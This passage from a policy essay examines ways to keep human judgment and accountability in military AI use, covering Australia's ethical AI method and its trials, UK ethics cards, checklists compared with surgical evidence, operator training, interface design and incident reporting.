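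Working backwards also shows the cost early. If obtaining employer records took two hours per case, Robodebt's 866,857 planned reviews would have needed about 1,000 staff for a year. At an assumed A$100 an hour, that would have cost A$173 million, against expected savings of A$1.1 billion. The savings would have covered the checks if they had been real, but many of the debts would have disappeared once staff had the records. A planner who started with the caseworker would probably have discovered this before Cabinet approved the scheme.

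Backward mapping also has weaknesses. A planner who starts from one Dutch childcare file will miss the bias in the risk model. Someone with authority still has to decide which behaviour is the problem. If a commander started from the trucks that escaped, the same method could produce an order to approve faster.

### The Australian method and its trials

Australia's method came out of a workshop in Canberra in 2019. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 104 people from 45 organisations spent three days proposing statements about what military AI should or should not do, and posted evidence for and against them on an online platform. The organisers sorted the results into five "facets" (responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability) and 20 topics, such as education, human factors and protected symbols.

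The method has three tools. A project team uses a checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators. A risk matrix lists each ethical risk and what the team will do about it. For riskier projects, the Defence Science and Technology Group, the government's defence research agency, also designed an assurance plan in which the contractor explains how its software will meet legal and ethical requirements. The workshop report does not represent official policy.

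In the first formal trial of the method, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022, *Case Study*) applied it to a hypothetical command system that would let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. They based the system on a research prototype from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, the prototype let one operator manage 17 vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people. It also has a module that leads the operator through nine steps before releasing a weapon.

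The trial found problems that a designer could act on. Too much information overwhelms operators, but a system that hides some of it when they are busy may hide something vital, making it unclear what they should answer for. Operators limited to a fixed menu of "plays" may see a better course and be unable to choose it. When two policies conflict, the software may settle the conflict without the operator knowing. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that the department decide how much operators must know about a recommendation before it is fair to hold them accountable, much the same question that diplomats in Geneva have left open.

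The trial took one person about three months of full-time work, or roughly three working days per topic, and several topics still needed more study. At that rate, covering the Pentagon's 378 reported AI projects would take about 95 staff years. Gaetjens and colleagues suggested rating each topic from 1 to 3 at the start and spending the time on the worst. They also asked for a glossary because people dispute the meaning of many of the method's terms.

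The second case was a real product, Athena AI, described in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article with the same title as the workshop report. Athena AI is a targeting aid that detects signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants and protected symbols, and warns the operator not to attack. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios of difficult decisions made on limited intelligence. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers used them to draw up a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Its risk matrix lists who must deal with each risk and when.

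This is closer to backward mapping than most such work, since it began with hard decisions at the point of attack. But the article's evidence of success is that the team followed the process and built what it calls "a genuine ethics-focused culture". Bornstein worked for the company, and Devitt, who led the workshop report, co-wrote both case studies. Neither study measured whether operators made better decisions. Independent testing of Athena AI was still in progress. It would be useful to measure how many surrendering soldiers the system recognised and how often operators then held their fire.

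The method's official standing is still uncertain. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) does not list it among its related documents. The new policy takes a simpler approach and gives each system an Accountable Officer, who changes as the system moves from purchase to service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document the system's risks and limitations and tell the successor about them. Done properly, this would pass the detector's poor record over cities from the test range to the unit. However, the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities, so the last handover, to the person at the screen, could still be missed.

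### Cards and checklists

*UK MOD AI Ethics Principles* is a British online ethics tool for developers, in the form of a set of discussion cards. King's College London built it with a consultancy and the defence science laboratory. It is organised as a "knowledge tree", with the principles on the trunk, ethical theory in the roots, practical advice in the leaves and case studies as fruit. Its makers held hundreds of interviews and found that many engineers who develop military AI had never formally studied ethics.

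The evidence on the cards so far shows that the format is popular, but not that it changes anyone's decisions. King's College London reports that more than 40,000 people in 172 countries have used its earlier online courses in military ethics, and that armed forces in Europe, Asia and the Americas have received its playing cards. An evaluation could give the cards to half of a group of similar projects and, six months later, compare how many requirements about operators each half had written.

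A good discussion may also end without anyone changing the design. The ministry has tried to guard against this by making a separate risk assessment compulsory. In the toolkit that officials showed the ethics panel in September 2024, a team first answers five questions about benefits and risks. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a medium risk means consulting experts, and a high risk requires more senior approval. Under one of the cards, *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, a team must repeat the assessment after a material change, such as a move from a non-operational to an operational setting. That would cover a truck detector that someone moves from the weekly summary to the target list. But the cards are for developers, and the detector's users are the people most likely to notice the move.

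*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, is a longer checklist for a British drone that would help medics sort battlefield casualties. It turns the five UK principles into tasks, adds principles from medical ethics, and has developers mark each section yes, no, partial or not applicable. Some items are specific, such as letting a medic repeat the triage or reject the drone's advice, but others, such as making the system's logic transparent, would be hard to fail. The checklist also refers teams to the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, and researchers have measured how that one affects patients.

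Surgical staff go through that checklist's 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, confirming, for instance, the patient's identity and the part of the body to be operated on. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published the first large study of the checklist in 2009. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a study of its introduction across Ontario, and in 2015 Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported a Norwegian trial.

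| Setting | Design | Patients with complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | Before and after | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Two hospitals in Norway | Random order of introduction | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that a checklist can work, because surgical departments started using it at randomly assigned times. Ontario's result is more useful as a warning to a ministry. Hospitals there reported very high compliance, but patients did hardly any better. The surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely reason was that staff had not actually used the checklist, despite reporting that they had. Patients in Ontario also had fewer complications to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

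Aviation has relied on checklists since the 1930s, and accidents have happened when crews skipped them. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit did not run the taxi checklist and tried to take off without extending the flaps. The warning that should have alerted them did not sound, and 156 people died.

These results don't transfer easily to AI ethics checklists. A surgical team checks a few visible facts at the moment of action, and anyone in the room can stop the operation. A developer fills in an AI checklist months before anyone uses the system, and many of its items call for an opinion. The Cove's five questions for legal officers to use before an AI-recommended strike are much closer to the surgical model. A targeting cell could also use the three pauses, with someone reading the image's age and the second source aloud before the commander decides.

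### Specialists and training

Another approach is to place people who understand AI in the units that use it. The US Army created a specialty for AI and machine-learning officers on 31 October 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025) and took applications from serving officers in January and February 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* presents the specialty as part of becoming a "data-centric" force. Selected officers get graduate-level training and practice in "building, deploying and maintaining" AI systems (Federal News Network, *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers*, 2025), and then owe three years of service.

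Such an officer could help a great deal, because someone who knows how the detector works might notice that the unit has moved from desert to city and ask for the test results. But the announced job is to make the systems run, and an officer whose career depends on successful software has a reason to play down its faults. The arrangement is also too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Orders could require these officers to report uses outside the tested conditions and give them the right to report to someone outside the unit. Britain's senior officers for Responsible AI have a different role, overseeing whole organisations. The American civilian-harm specialists came closer to this one, because questioning targets was part of their job.

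Operators need training, as both Australian case studies recommend. Roberson and colleagues wanted operators to learn when to trust the AI, when to cross-check it and how to read its confidence ratings. The evidence on general instruction is discouraging. Automation bias can persist despite training and warnings, and a little knowledge of AI seemed to increase reliance on it in the aircraft experiment. The West Point results suggest but do not prove that training on a particular system's known mistakes works better.

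Certification should test whether operators catch errors. An examiner could hide wrong recommendations among right ones and count both the mistakes the operator catches and the good advice the operator rejects. The test needs many planted errors, because an operator who catches four of five might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Catching 16 of 20 narrows the range only to between 56% and 94%. Examinees also know that the test contains errors, so they will be more alert than they are late in a quiet shift. Planting an occasional false detection in routine work would be more realistic, provided the system made it impossible for operators to strike the false target.

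A certificate should also lapse when the software changes, because an operator who learned that version 3 confuses tankers with buses may not know what mistakes version 4 makes.

### What the screen shows and what the officer writes

In a briefing to the British ethics panel in December 2025, Alex Blanchard pointed out that a wrong output does harm only if someone accepts it and acts on it. Safeguards should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. The UK Ministry of Defence recorded that panel members also wanted more attention to ways for people to disagree with the machine.

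The simplest method is to show the age of the data. A date in small type does little, so the display might turn grey when an image is older than the limit set in the orders. That limit is essential because commanders may go ahead even when they know their data is old, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

Uncertainty is harder to show, because officers can easily misread a score such as 0.94. "In tests over cities, about one box in six was right" is a much better warning, but it depends on a test in similar conditions. Gaetjens and colleagues thought confidence measures could help, but that someone first had to find out which kinds help, when they help, and what training people need to read them.

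Interfaces can also make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, including one that asked for the person's own answer first. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply adding explanations, but participants liked them least. Although the task was about food and involved no combat pressure, the experiment measured the effect of an interface, and most AI ethics tools lack such evidence. An armed force that chose software by operator preference could easily discard the safer designs.

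Agencies can also require officers to give reasons for accepting an AI system's advice, not only for overruling it. Many systems require reasons only for overruling. Allegheny County's supervisor rule similarly made agreeing easier than overruling. If both choices take the same effort, officers have less reason to approve just to save time. Auditors could also use the reasons to check whether officers accept weaker evidence in villages they consider hostile.

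If officers must type a justification for each target, spending 45 seconds on each of 100 targets takes 75 minutes of a ten-hour shift. They would soon find a sentence the software accepts and paste it in every time. A specific fact, such as what the second source showed, is harder to fake than a justification. The experiments on accountability and automation bias support the requirement indirectly, but a direct test in a targeting cell or a benefits office would be much stronger evidence.

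### Reports from inside and audits from outside

One model for reporting mistakes comes from aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and others since 1976. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, and NASA removes their names from the reports. Because NASA doesn't punish anyone, people have less to fear from reporting a near miss. The reports are voluntary, so they show what kinds of problems occur but not how often.

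A military version would have to collect near misses, including false detections that officers caught. Otherwise developers would learn only from the strikes that went wrong. Australia's new policy requires reviews after incidents, which is a start, but these begin when somebody notices harm. The British panel suggested that future doctrine could track where AI systems informed the many small actions leading to a decision, and how people checked them. After a bad strike, an investigator could then find every other target that was based on the same faulty record.

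Outside auditors can see failures that no unit would report. The 2026 American audit, for example, found four projects without aligned requirements. Australian defence answers to parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for its intelligence agencies, an inspector-general. However, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is developing the ways to monitor compliance with the AI policy, and it also "governs, manages and accelerates" the department's use of AI. An office that has to both accelerate the use of AI and monitor compliance will find it awkward to report that a popular system should stop. Audits are also slow and usually examine documents. To learn about frontline decisions, an auditor would have to review a random sample of approvals with the screen as the officer saw it.

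### Paperwork and speed

Each of these methods adds work, and many officers will see it as paperwork. Elmore similarly argued that tighter control from the top creates more checkpoints, each of which can cause delay, and that subordinates come to wait for guidance instead of using their own judgment. The surgical results in Ontario suggest that a completed form can also wrongly convince managers that someone did the work. The British panel agreed that the cards must not become a box-ticking exercise, but the cards themselves cannot prevent that.

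People who run these programmes reply that clear limits speed projects up. British panel members said ethics provides "clear boundaries that allow confident decision-making and faster progress". Another of the cards, *What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, tells developers that early attention to ethics could be a "selling point". The Pentagon's 2022 plan made a similar case. None of these statements came with a comparison of project times with and without the limits.

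A clear rule can plausibly save time where it replaces a slow referral. Suppose ten teams each wait 30 days for a committee to approve a new use of AI, or 300 days in all. If published limits let eight of them approve their own low-risk uses in two days, the total falls to 76 days. If the limits are so vague that all ten still go to the committee, and each spends two more days on a form, the total rises to 320. The British toolkit, which sends only the riskier projects to experts and senior officials, would save time if teams can tell which category their projects are in.

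Good limits can bring a detector into service sooner, but they will make some individual strikes slower. Once an officer is looking at a detection, checking a second source takes time however clear the rule is. A commander who was told that responsible AI would make everything faster may feel misled and start signing waivers. It would be more honest to tell commanders about both effects and to supply the staff for the extra checks.
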